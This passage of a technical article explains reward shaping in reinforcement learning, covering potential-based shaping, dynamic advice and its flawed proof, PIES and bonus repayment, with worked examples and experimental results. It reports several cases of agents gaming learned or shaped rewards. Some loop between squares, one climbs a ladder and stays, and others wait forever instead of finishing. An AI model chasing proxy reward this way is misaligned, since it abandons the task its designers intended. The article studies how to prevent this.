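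Looking ahead also helped robots cope with new situations. Among the robots that had succeeded in the continuing maze, 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99 could find the water from all ten squares off the shortest route. When Knox and Stone blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another, compared with 1 of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower discount factor. Knox and Stone take this as evidence that far-sighted robots had learned something about the goal itself. But they caution that in the first test some robots may have had more experience of the squares off the route.

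The method worked less well when the robot mainly updated the values of states near its current position. Q-learning does this too, and large tasks usually require it. With γ = 0.99 in the continuing maze, these robots took a median of 250 steps to first find the water, compared with 70 for robots that recalculated every square. Knox and Stone suspect that the bias towards praise is again responsible. All values start at 0, so squares where the robot has earned praise have higher values than unvisited squares, and the robot tends to stay near them.

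Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, also tested a continuing version of Mountain Car with the same 19 models of human feedback. With γ = 0.99, agents reached the top of the hill 153 steps sooner on average than in the episodic version. But they did best with γ = 0.7 and especially badly above 0.9. Knox and Stone therefore recommend low discount factors for current applications and higher ones mainly for research.

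### When a slight confusion of means and ends does great harm

Making a task continuing helps only if the agent can soon earn more praise after reaching the goal. Marklund and colleagues analyze a task in which it can't. They compare policies by their average reward per step, without discounting. In their model, r(s) is the true reward for being in a state, and V*(s) is the value of that state, meaning the total future reward under the best policy after subtracting the long-run average from each step. A learned reward r̂ confuses the two if, apart from its scale and a constant, it is a mixture of both:

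r̂(s) = (1 − β) r(s) + β V*(s)

The number β is the degree of confusion. At 0 the learned reward is correct, and at 1 it treats value entirely as reward.

The example has three states: a common state, a stepping stone and a goal. In each state the agent can stay or try to move on. From the common state, an attempt to move on succeeds only with a small probability ε. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step it spends on the stepping stone, and moving on from there always leads to the goal. At the goal it receives a large reward M, but it then has to return to the common state.

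Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 1,000. The best policy is to always move on. It averages about 9.8 per step, although the agent spends 98% of its time in the common state. The table shows the learned reward when β is only 0.05, with values measured relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 979 | 48 |
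| Goal | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 |

The learned reward looks almost right, and it is still by far the highest at the goal. But an agent that stays on the stepping stone collects 48 per step, while one that keeps moving on averages about 10. So the agent stays, and its true average reward falls from 9.8 to −1, the lowest any policy can get. With these numbers, any β above about 0.011 has the same effect.

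Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the confusion is. For any β, the agent gets the worst possible average if ε is less than β/3 and M is greater than 9/β². These bounds are conservative. For β = 0.05 they require M to be above 3,600, although 1,000 was enough in the example.

They identify two features that make a task vulnerable:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
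- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

The corridor robot that stopped at C was in a similar situation, because it could dock only once but wait next to the dock forever.

Heavy discounting would also help here. With the same learned reward and γ = 0.9, staying on the stepping stone is worth 480, while moving on is worth more than 900. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 4,800 and moving on only about 2,000.

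A common way of learning rewards from people can produce this confusion. A person watches two short clips of behavior and chooses the better one, and the software treats the choice as depending only on the reward collected within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider how promising each clip's final state is. They prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V* plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, a goal reward of 1.02 would then be enough to keep the agent on the stepping stone. With longer clips, the software learns a mixture of reward and value.

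The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real learned rewards. But they point to similar behavior in a 2018 study by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key it needs to complete the level, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In the 2026 version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues add that a video shows a high learned reward as the agent climbs the ladder. The agent could return to the top rung repeatedly, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

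## Shaping built from differences in potential

Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to go in circles, because the agent has to give back on the return trip whatever it gained on the way out. If Φ(s) is the potential that the designer attaches to state s, a move from s to s′ adds this amount to the environment's reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that R + F has the same set of best policies as R, even when the potential is inaccurate. An inaccurate potential may still slow the agent's learning, for example if a designer gives high potentials to useless states.

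### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the second bracket, once multiplied by γ, subtracts it again. The same happens to every potential along the way except the first and the last. After T steps, the total is

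γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, so the first term disappears as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, designers remove the term by giving the final state a potential of zero. In both cases, the total is −Φ(s₀) regardless of the route the agent takes.

All the actions available in a state start from that same state, so shaping changes their values by the same amount:

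learned value of action a in state s = true value − Φ(s)

This holds for the values of any fixed policy as well as for the optimal values. In the wait-or-finish problem, let the start state have a potential of 0.5 and the end a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, each wait adds 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, and finishing adds 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Finishing is now worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and waiting is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.4. The true values are 1 and 0.9, so both are too low by exactly 0.5 and the agent still finishes. Other potentials work the same way:

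| Potential of the start state | Added for each wait | Added for finishing | Learned value of waiting | Learned value of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −5 | −4.1 | −4 |
| −2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.9 | 3 |

With a potential of −2, the agent gets a shaping reward of 0.2 for each wait and 2 for finishing. The discounted bonuses for waiting forever also add up to 2, so the agent gains nothing by staying. When a trainer gave the same bonus for waiting but nothing for finishing, the agent waited forever. The action gap is 0.1 in every row, whatever the size of the shaping reward.

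Anyone who needs the true values can add the potential back, which gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the potential depends only on the state, the best policy doesn't require this correction, because an agent that picks the highest-valued action makes the same choice with or without it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) treats the correction as necessary for the best policy too, which is too strict in this case. The correction does affect the policy if the designer attaches potentials to individual actions, since subtracting different amounts from different actions can change their ranking.

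Ng and colleagues also showed the converse, that any added reward not built from differences in potential may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) likewise state that every such reward goes wrong in some task. It can still be harmless in others. A bonus of 0.05 per wait, which doesn't come from any potential, was harmless when γ was 0.9 but harmful when γ was 0.99. A designer who doesn't know the action gaps can't tell these cases apart in advance. According to Bahrpeyma, multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also safe.

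### Why the final state needs a potential of zero

Normally the agent receives γΦ(s′) on arriving in state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on the next step. If the episode ends in s′, there is no next step, so the agent keeps γΦ(s′). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that final states therefore need a potential of zero.

For example, suppose a room has two exits. The left exit gives a reward of 1 and the right exit gives 0.5, but the designer wrongly believes that the right one is better and gives it a potential of 1 and everything else a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward for the right exit is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the agent takes it, and further training won't correct the mistake.

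A nonzero potential at the end can do harm even if there is only one way to end, because the agent may be able to avoid ending. In the wait-or-finish problem, suppose the potential is −2 at the end and 0 at the start. Finishing is then worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and waiting forever is worth 0, so the agent waits.

The rule preserves the best policy but can make early training more dangerous. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid where a line of lava with a single gap blocked the way to the goal. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. One potential was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal divided by the distance at the start, so it rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Lava also had a potential of 0 because it ended the episode. An agent halfway to the goal therefore gained 0.5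 in shaping reward by stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 by stepping towards the goal.

This doesn't increase total reward in the long run, because every ending gives the same shaping total and only the goal gives task reward. But untrained agents haven't learned that yet, and in the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes with this shaping ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. With a potential based on the walking distance around obstacles, only 29% of early episodes ended in lava, and the agents' final success rate was 93%, compared with 76% without shaping and 61% with the straight-line potential. Each figure is an average over ten runs. In the researchers' planned tests, agents learned faster with the walking-distance potential than without shaping, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential made no significant difference.

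Time limits are a borderline case. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, set the potential to zero whenever the software cuts an episode short. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential unchanged and accept a small error. With their limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

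### A potential works like a starting guess

For an agent that stores its estimates in a table, potential-based shaping is the same as choosing different starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents that go through the same experience. One receives the shaping reward, while the other starts with the potential of each state added to that state's entries in the table. He proved that every update changes both tables by the same amount.

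A single update shows why. The unshaped agent's estimate for the next state is higher than the shaped agent's by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to its target. The estimate being updated is also higher, by Φ(s), and the update subtracts that estimate from the target. The net difference is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is exactly the shaping reward the other agent receives.

In the wait-or-finish problem with a potential of 0.5, suppose the shaped agent's entries start at 0, the other agent's start at 0.5, and the step size is 0.5. Both agents finish once and then wait once in the next episode:

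| | Finishing, shaped agent | Finishing, raised start | Waiting, shaped agent | Waiting, raised start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After finishing once | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After waiting once | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0875 | 0.5875 |

The tables always differ by 0.5. The two agents also behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between values in a state. This is true of agents that always pick the highest-valued action, agents that do so except for occasional random actions, and agents that use softmax, which picks higher-valued actions with higher probability.

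Under Watkins and Dayan's conditions, starting values lose their influence over time, so knowledge supplied as a potential can speed up or slow down learning but can't bias the result. Wiewiora therefore suggests that designers who store values in a table skip the shaping reward and set the starting values directly. Because the two methods are equivalent, a poor potential can be as harmful as poor starting values. If the starting values are too low, the number of steps an agent needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Starting values that are too high avoid this problem in tasks without randomness.

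The proof covers value estimates stored in a table and potentials that stay fixed. Wiewiora left continuous states as an open question. With a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence still holds.

The best fixed potential seems to be the true optimal value of each state. In the wait-or-finish problem that value is 1, so finishing earns a total of 0 and waiting earns −0.1. A trainer who rated each action by how far it falls short of the best one would give the same rewards. The agent no longer has to look ahead, since the best action in each state is the one that earns 0.

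Even this potential can fail to help if the starting values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25 by 25 grid. Agents whose entries started at 0 learned quickly, but those whose entries started at 1 or −1 still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. When all entries start at 1, every action at first turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all, often several times. When they start at −1, even a bad action turns out better than expected, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first.

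One solution is to add the same constant c to the potential of every non-final state. This changes the reward by −(1 − γ)c on each step that doesn't end the episode, so designers can choose c to cancel the mismatch between the rewards and the agent's initial value estimates. In a grid where only the goal gave a reward, agents reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched their initial value estimates.

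The reward on the last step of an episode changes by −c, which can be a much larger change. In a version of the grid with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, the constant must be −20 if entries start at 0. Any ending then earns an immediate bonus of about 20, even an artificial one caused by the time limit. Some agents learned the task very quickly, while others kept returning to a square where an episode had once run out of time.

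The same adjustment helped agents with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where each step also gives a reward of -1, the agents whose shift cancelled this penalty learned the best policies most reliably. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, shifts in one direction worked well, but shifts in the other kept performance near zero. These failures probably occurred because a shift that makes the potentials strongly negative gives the agent a large immediate reward for dropping the pole.

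Shifting the potential doesn't fix every problem. In a version of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid with walls instead of lava, agents that could see only the nearest squares got stuck in loops in three of ten runs with the walking-distance potential and in none without shaping. The cause is unknown. One possible cause was that the potential was negative, which gave the agents a small positive reward even for standing still. But when the researchers shifted the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, two of ten runs still failed.

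### Potentials that change during training

People's opinions about which states are promising may change, and so may a computer model's. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to changing potentials in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). In Bahrpeyma's notation, the shaping reward for step k is

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

As with replay buffers, the shaping term must use Φₖ(s) for the state the agent leaves and Φₖ₊₁(s′) for the state it enters. The next step then subtracts the same Φₖ₊₁(s′) that this step added, so the terms cancel as before and the total is −Φ₀(s₀).

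Suppose the start state's potential falls from 0.5 to 0 while the agent is waiting. The correct shaping reward for that wait is 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. If the agent then finishes, it receives no further shaping reward, so its total is the same as if it had finished at once. If the software used the old potential both before and after the wait, the shaping reward for waiting would be only −0.05. The agent would then receive 0.45 more by waiting first than by finishing at once. That is much more than the action gap of 0.1, so the mistake would make waiting the better choice.

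With the correct pairing, shaping never changes the best policy, but it does change the learned values. At any moment, the correct value of an action under the shaped reward is its true value minus the state's current potential. If the potential of the start state rises from 0 to 0.5, the correct values of finishing and waiting fall from 1 and 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.4. These values keep drifting for as long as the potential does.

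The agent's behavior can suffer during these changes because it updates only one entry at a time. Suppose its entries are 1 for finishing and 0.9 for waiting when the potential rises to 0.5 between episodes, its step size is 0.1, and it doesn't explore. After it finishes three times, the entry for finishing has dropped to about 0.86, while the entry for waiting is still 0.9 from the old potential, so the agent starts to wait. It waits 34 times over several episodes before both entries have fallen far enough for it to finish every time. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns which policy is best rather than what the agent does while learning. With a table, designers could avoid the problem by subtracting 0.5 from both entries when the potential rises.

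Random changes in the potential do less damage than drift. If the potential is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability at every step, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the entries settle at 0.75 and 0.65, the true values minus the average potential.

A changing potential can also settle down by itself. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's own estimates as the potential, multiplied by a constant η:

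Φ(s) = η × (highest current estimate in s)

The potential changes whenever the estimates do, so it could in principle keep them changing forever. The estimates provably converge anyway if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). They end up too low by η/(1 + η) times the true value of the state. When γ is 0.9, the upper limit for η is about 0.053. With η = 0.05, the agent in the wait-or-finish problem would learn 0.952 for finishing and 0.852 for waiting. The action gap is still 0.1, and multiplying the higher estimate by 1.05 recovers the true value of 1.

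Adamczyk and colleagues got their best results with η far outside this range. They tested the method on 40 Atari games with DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and the median score rose from 45% to 60% of human level. The best setting overall was η ≈ 2, but the proof requires η to be below about 0.005 for the γ = 0.99 they used. The scores are therefore evidence that the method can help agents play better, but the proof doesn't show that the agents' value estimates converged. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 of the 40 games and got worse in 6. These counts are probably too favorable, because the researchers picked the best of six values of η for each game after seeing the scores.

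### Why praise and blame don't come from a potential

Suppose a trainer in the wait-or-finish problem says "right" (+1) when the agent finishes and "wrong" (−1) when it waits. Waiting leads back to the same state, so a potential of Φ in that state would add 0.9Φ − Φ = −0.1Φ. This equals −1 only if Φ is 10. But then finishing would add −10 instead of +1, so no potential can produce this feedback.

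In this problem, the potential-based shaping reward for finishing is always ten times the one for waiting and has the same sign. To keep the feedback potential-based, a trainer who takes away 0.05 for each wait would also have to take away 0.5 for finishing, the correct action, which few people would think to do.

The mismatch arises because people praise and blame actions, while a potential describes only states. If two actions in a state lead to the same next state, they must get the same shaping reward, even if the trainer approves of only one. When γ is close to 1, the shaping rewards around a loop must also add up to nearly zero, so any praise on the way out has to be matched by about as much blame on the way back. People give more praise than blame, so their feedback rarely balances in this way.

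Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested what happens when agents are rewarded for each increase in the straight-line potential but not penalized for decreases, much as Randløv and Alstrøm had first done with their bicycle. Agents could then collect about 2.0 by moving back and forth between two squares, but at most 1 by reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and nearly all of their test episodes contained loops. With the same distances in the potential-based form, all ten agents learned the grid with walls and seven of ten learned the one with lava.

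Several researchers have tried to convert arbitrary feedback into a potential automatically, but this raises difficulties. Asking people for information about states from the start is simpler.

### Potentials from people and models

A person can supply a potential by naming intermediate states that the agent should reach. Ng and colleagues described potentials built from subgoals and from the distance to the goal. In the fifty-square corridor, suppose someone names square 25 as a milestone, and the software assigns a potential of 1 to that square and every later one, and 0 to the rest. With γ = 0.9, the robot earns 0.9 for stepping onto square 25 and loses 1 for stepping back. It gets useful feedback halfway to the dock but can't gain reward by stepping back and forth.

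If the person names a useless side room instead, the robot earns 0.9 for entering and loses 1 for leaving. If it stays, it loses 0.1 per step, which also comes to a discounted total of 1 if it never leaves. The robot may waste time there early on, but it doesn't get stuck permanently.

Some milestones, such as picking up a key, are events rather than places. The state must then record whether the event has happened so that the potential can be computed from it.

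Past square 25, the robot loses 0.1 on every step, even when it moves forward. Müller and Kudenko show that a smoothly rising positive potential also gives small improvements a negative reward. With γ = 0.9, a step has to raise the potential by more than 11% for the shaping reward to be positive. They recommend potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, so that each step forward can raise the potential by a large enough percentage. Designers can also derive potentials from demonstrations of the task or from formulas in which users specify what should happen and in what order.

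Another way to build a potential is to judge which of two states is closer to the goal. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a vision-language model, an AI system that can interpret both images and text, to make this judgment. A person describes the task in one sentence, such as "Open the microwave door." The vision-language model then compares pairs of images from the robot's training, and a second model learns from these comparisons to score each image. The software converts the score into a potential between 0 and 0.9, which stays below the goal's reward of 1 so that reaching the goal always brings a positive reward.

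They tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, with five training runs for each. To save computing time they used small vision-language models, which were often wrong:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% |
| Turn a stove knob | 70.2% |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% |
| Press a button | 59.4% |
| Open a window | 54.7% |
| Open a door | 48.5% |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% |

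Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time, but one of the two vision-language models chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons on its four tasks.

Despite these errors, robots trained with the potential earned more of the true task reward on all seven tasks than robots trained without shaping, although the improvement was slight for the door and the drawer. Adding the learned score directly to the reward, as many systems do, helped with the window and the microwave but interfered with learning on the button, the stove knob and the light switch.

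In a separate test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. When every answer was wrong, the shaped robots did worse than the unshaped ones early in training, but they still learned the task and were ahead by the end. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected exploration was better than aimless exploration. These results fit the theory well, which holds that errors in a potential affect how fast an agent learns but don't change what it learns, as errors in a directly added reward can.

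The experiments measured true task reward, so they show how well the policies performed but not whether the value estimates had converged. The software retrained the potential throughout training and recalculated the stored shaping rewards each time, so the targets for those estimates kept changing. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that these frequent changes may hinder convergence, and they leave the design of agents that can handle them to future work.

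## Correcting arbitrary advice so that the best policy survives

Since praise and blame rarely come from a potential, several researchers have looked for ways to accept any feedback a person gives and alter it so that it can't change the best policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) lists three things such a method should do: accept any reward function as advice, leave the best policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. Two of the three are easy to achieve. Adding praise directly to the reward accepts any advice and can speed up learning, while ignoring the advice leaves the best policy unchanged.

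### Learning a potential from advice

One shortcut is to use the praise as a potential for each state and action. In the wait-or-finish problem, suppose a trainer's bonus of 0.2 for waiting becomes a potential of 0.2 for that action. When the agent waits twice in a row, the first wait adds 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02, so the praise becomes a small penalty. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues describe the same difficulty in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015): if an expert encourages an action in two neighboring states, the two potentials can cancel and the advice disappears.

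Their method, *dynamic potential-based advice*, instead looks for a potential whose differences reproduce the advice. The agent keeps a second table, Φ(s, a), and updates it after every step alongside its Q-values:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −H + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next and β is a step size. The update has the same form as the one for Q-values, but it learns from the human reward with its sign reversed. The agent then trains on the environment reward plus

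F = γΦ_new(s′, a′) − Φ_old(s, a)

The reversed sign makes F match the advice. Once the second table has settled, Φ(s, a) equals −H + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, and rearranging gives F = H. For example, suppose an agent always waits, the trainer gives it 0.2 each time, and γ = 0.9. Φ for waiting settles at −2.0, so each wait adds 0.9 × (−2.0) + 2.0 = 0.2, the same amount the trainer gave.

Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the learned value of each action would equal its true value minus Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of training. If the potential started at zero everywhere, the learned values would be the true ones, and the best policy would survive any advice. They also argued that the Q-values and the potential both converge if the step size for the Q-values shrinks faster than the one for the potential. They needed convergence only to show that F matches the advice, and believed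 that the best policy would survive even if the potential never converged.

The experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The advice was a reward of 1 for every step right or down, which an agent can collect forever by going back and forth. An agent that received this reward directly got worse during training as it discovered such loops. An agent with dynamic advice learned much faster than one without advice. The results are averages over 50 runs of 100 episodes each.

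The other test was a version of CartPole with up to 10,000 steps per episode and a small reward for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table shows the average number of steps in the last tenth of training.

| Use of the advice | Best discount factor for each method | Discount factor of 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Added directly to the reward | 9,511 | 6,357 |
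| Used as a potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Dynamic advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Dynamic advice did best in both columns. But the advice in both tasks was good, so neither task tested advice that favored the wrong behavior. In pole balancing, a loop that earns reward also does no harm, because the aim is to keep going.

### The error in the proof

The two claims about dynamic advice can't both hold. If F matches the advice on average, an agent trained on R + F learns from the same average rewards as one trained on R + H, and R + H can have a different best policy from R.

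Behboudian and colleagues found the faulty step. (Harutyunyan was one of them.) When the shaping rewards are added up from some step t onwards, they cancel down to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at that moment. The original proof did the sum only from the first step of training, where the potential is still Φ₀, and then applied the result to every later step. The correct relation is

learned value of action a in state s = true value − Φₜ(s, a)

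The mistake matters because this potential differs between actions, so it can change their ranking.

For example, if the agent always waits, the true value of waiting is 0 and the true value of finishing is 1. The potentials are −2.0 for waiting and 0 for finishing, so the learned values are 2.0 and 1. The agent therefore keeps waiting, as it did when the trainer's bonus was added directly to the reward.

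This also means that the agent's success in the 20 by 20 grid was probably temporary. If the potential had settled there, that agent would have been learning from the same average rewards as the one that got stuck in loops.

Behboudian and colleagues used a four-square grid to confirm the flaw. Reaching the goal earned 1, every other step earned 0, and a deliberately bad expert gave 1 for each move away from the goal. The discount factor was only 0.3, but the advice still made avoiding the goal more rewarding than reaching it. An agent next to the goal that repeatedly steps away and back collects 1 on every other step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10, while entering the goal is worth 1. Over 50 runs, agents with dynamic advice failed to converge to the best policy. Raising the initial rate of random exploration to as much as half of all actions didn't help.

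### What the correction costs

Following the correct relation, the agent adds the current potential back before comparing actions, so it chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a). For the agent that always waits, this gives 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 for waiting and 1 + 0 = 1 for finishing. These are the true values, so the agent switches to finishing. In the four-square grid, the corrected agents found the best policy despite the bad expert.

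When Behboudian and colleagues tested a good expert, who rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. This happened because the expert's rewards make the potential more negative. The agent adds back the latest potential, which is lower than the earlier ones that shaped its rewards, so the correction subtracts more than the expert's rewards added.

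The arithmetic is simple for an agent in the wait-or-finish problem that gets 0.2 for finishing, which is good advice. Suppose both tables start at 0, the step size is 0.1 for the Q-values and 0.5 for the potential, and the agent finishes three times:

| Times finished | Learned value | Potential | Sum used to choose | Estimate without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
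| 3 | 0.295 | −0.175 | 0.12 | 0.271 |

After one praised finish, the agent has no more reason to finish than it did before. Each update changes the sum by the same amount as an update without advice, plus the latest change in the potential. Praise lowers the potential, so at first it pushes the agent away from the praised action, whether that action is good or bad. Once the potential stops changing, the advice has no effect.

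### Keeping advice out of the value estimates

Behboudian and colleagues' own proposal, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the environment reward only. It learns a separate table of advice values, A(s, a), from the human reward only, and combines the two when it picks an action:

choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

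The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The designer chooses the constant C. The pseudocode in Behboudian's (2020) master's thesis of the same title also stops updating the advice values once the weight is 0. From then on the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner, and it converges to the best policy under the usual conditions.

Suppose a trainer gives 0.2 for each wait, and a Q-learning agent already has the true values of 0.9 for waiting and 1 for finishing. If the agent keeps waiting, the advice value of waiting approaches 2.0, and the agent compares 0.9 + 2.0ξ with 1. It waits until ξ drops below 0.05, which happens in episode 49 with C = 50 and in episode 6 with C = 5. Because ξ changes only between episodes, without a time limit or some random exploration the agent could wait forever in the first episode and ξ would never fall.

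In PIES, human reward never enters the Q-values, so a Q-learning agent's estimates converge to the true optimal returns however much the trainer's standards drift, as long as the agent keeps trying every action. Behboudian and colleagues used Sarsa, which estimates the value of the policy the agent is currently following. Its estimates also include only environment reward, but while the weight on the advice is above 0, they are estimates for a policy that the advice has influenced. They can approach the optimal values only after that influence ends.

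In the four-square grid, agents with PIES found the best policy despite the bad expert and learned slightly faster with the good one. The task was so easy that agents without advice also needed only a few episodes. The benefit was clearer with good advice in the 20 by 20 grid and in pole balancing, where agents with PIES learned faster than both unadvised agents and those using the corrected version of dynamic advice.

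These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers chose the best value of C for each kind of advice. Among the values they tried in the four-square grid, 5 was best for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know how good a trainer's feedback will be can't make that choice in advance. The guarantee holds for any C, but a large value lets bad advice mislead the agent for longer, and a small one discards good advice early.

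### Giving a bonus and taking it back

Another line of work began with *exploration bonuses*, which software adds to the reward when an agent reaches unfamiliar states. An agent may pursue these bonuses instead of its task, just as it may pursue a trainer's praise. The bonuses also change during training, because states become familiar as the agent visits them. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that dynamic advice assumes feedback stable enough for its second table to converge, and that most exploration bonuses are not that stable.

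Their method, *generalized reward matching*, gives the agent each bonus when it earns it and subtracts it later in the same episode. If Fₜ is the bonus at step t, the agent receives

Fₜ − Σ m(t, i) Fᵢ / γ^(t−i)

where the sum runs over all steps i up to t, and m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the agent pays back at step t. Dividing by a power of γ charges interest for the delay, so that after discounting the repayment exactly cancels the bonus.

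Suppose a trainer gives a bonus of 0.2 for each wait, and one step later the software subtracts the bonus divided by the discount factor, 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.222. If the agent waits once and then finishes, its return is 0.2 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.222) ≈ 0.9, which is the true value. Finishing at once still returns 1, so the bonus no longer makes waiting worthwhile.

The proof that the best policies stay the same has three conditions:

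- The agent pays back every bonus in full before the episode ends.
- No repayment comes before its bonus.
- A bonus depends only on what the agent has done so far, not on its later actions.

Live praise meets the last condition because a trainer can't react to something that hasn't happened yet. Systems that assign feedback to earlier steps may break it, as Iavorskaia and colleagues' takeover penalties do. The trainer's standards can change freely, since the software subtracts whatever amount it gave.

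However, the learned values are lower than the true returns by the amount still to be deducted from the agent's reward. That amount is the same for every action in the current situation, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but a table with one entry per state and action can't record it. In the wait-or-finish problem, an agent that mostly finishes at once and only occasionally tries waiting keeps an entry of nearly 1 for finishing, because it rarely has a deduction pending. The target for its first wait is then about 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so it may start to prefer waiting even though the full return from waiting is only 0.9. The proof covers the total reward over an episode, and to take full advantage of it, an agent needs to know the pending deduction or have some kind of memory.

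The designer also has to decide when to take the bonus back. With an immediate repayment the bonus would have no effect at all. A longer delay gives the agent more time to benefit from the hint before it learns that the bonus is worth nothing overall. Forbes and colleagues compared several delays in DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for a square shrank with each visit. These are the results with the largest bonus they tried and γ = 0.995, for versions that also subtracted the average bonus:

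| Treatment of the bonus | Steps to the goal after training | Training steps needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Did not learn | – |
| Never taken back | 62.0 | 6.07 |
| Taken back at the end of the episode | 51.2 | 1.26 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 38.0 | 1.19 |
| Taken back after 1 step | 37.5 | 1.67 |

Agents that kept the bonus took longer routes because they stopped to collect more of it. Taking the bonus back after ten steps worked well in all the settings, but other delays were less reliable. When the average was not subtracted, agents whose bonuses were all taken back at the end never learned the task in this setting. A steady stream of bonuses followed by one large deduction can initially teach an agent that the end of an episode is bad.

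They also tested tabular Q-learning on a small grid beside a cliff, where an agent needs no bonus to learn. A novelty bonus that was never subtracted slowed learning from about 500 episodes to about 4,000. When the bonus was subtracted one step later, the agent reliably found the shortest route, so having no record of the amount still to be subtracted did no lasting harm there.

Long episodes are a more serious problem. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version that takes back all the bonuses at the end of the episode. If an episode lasts 4,500 steps and γ is 0.99, the final deduction for an early bonus is more than 10¹⁹ times the bonus itself. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that, as a result, agents playing Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, almost immediately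 settled on standing still and never scored a point.

### Changing only the rewards that would mislead

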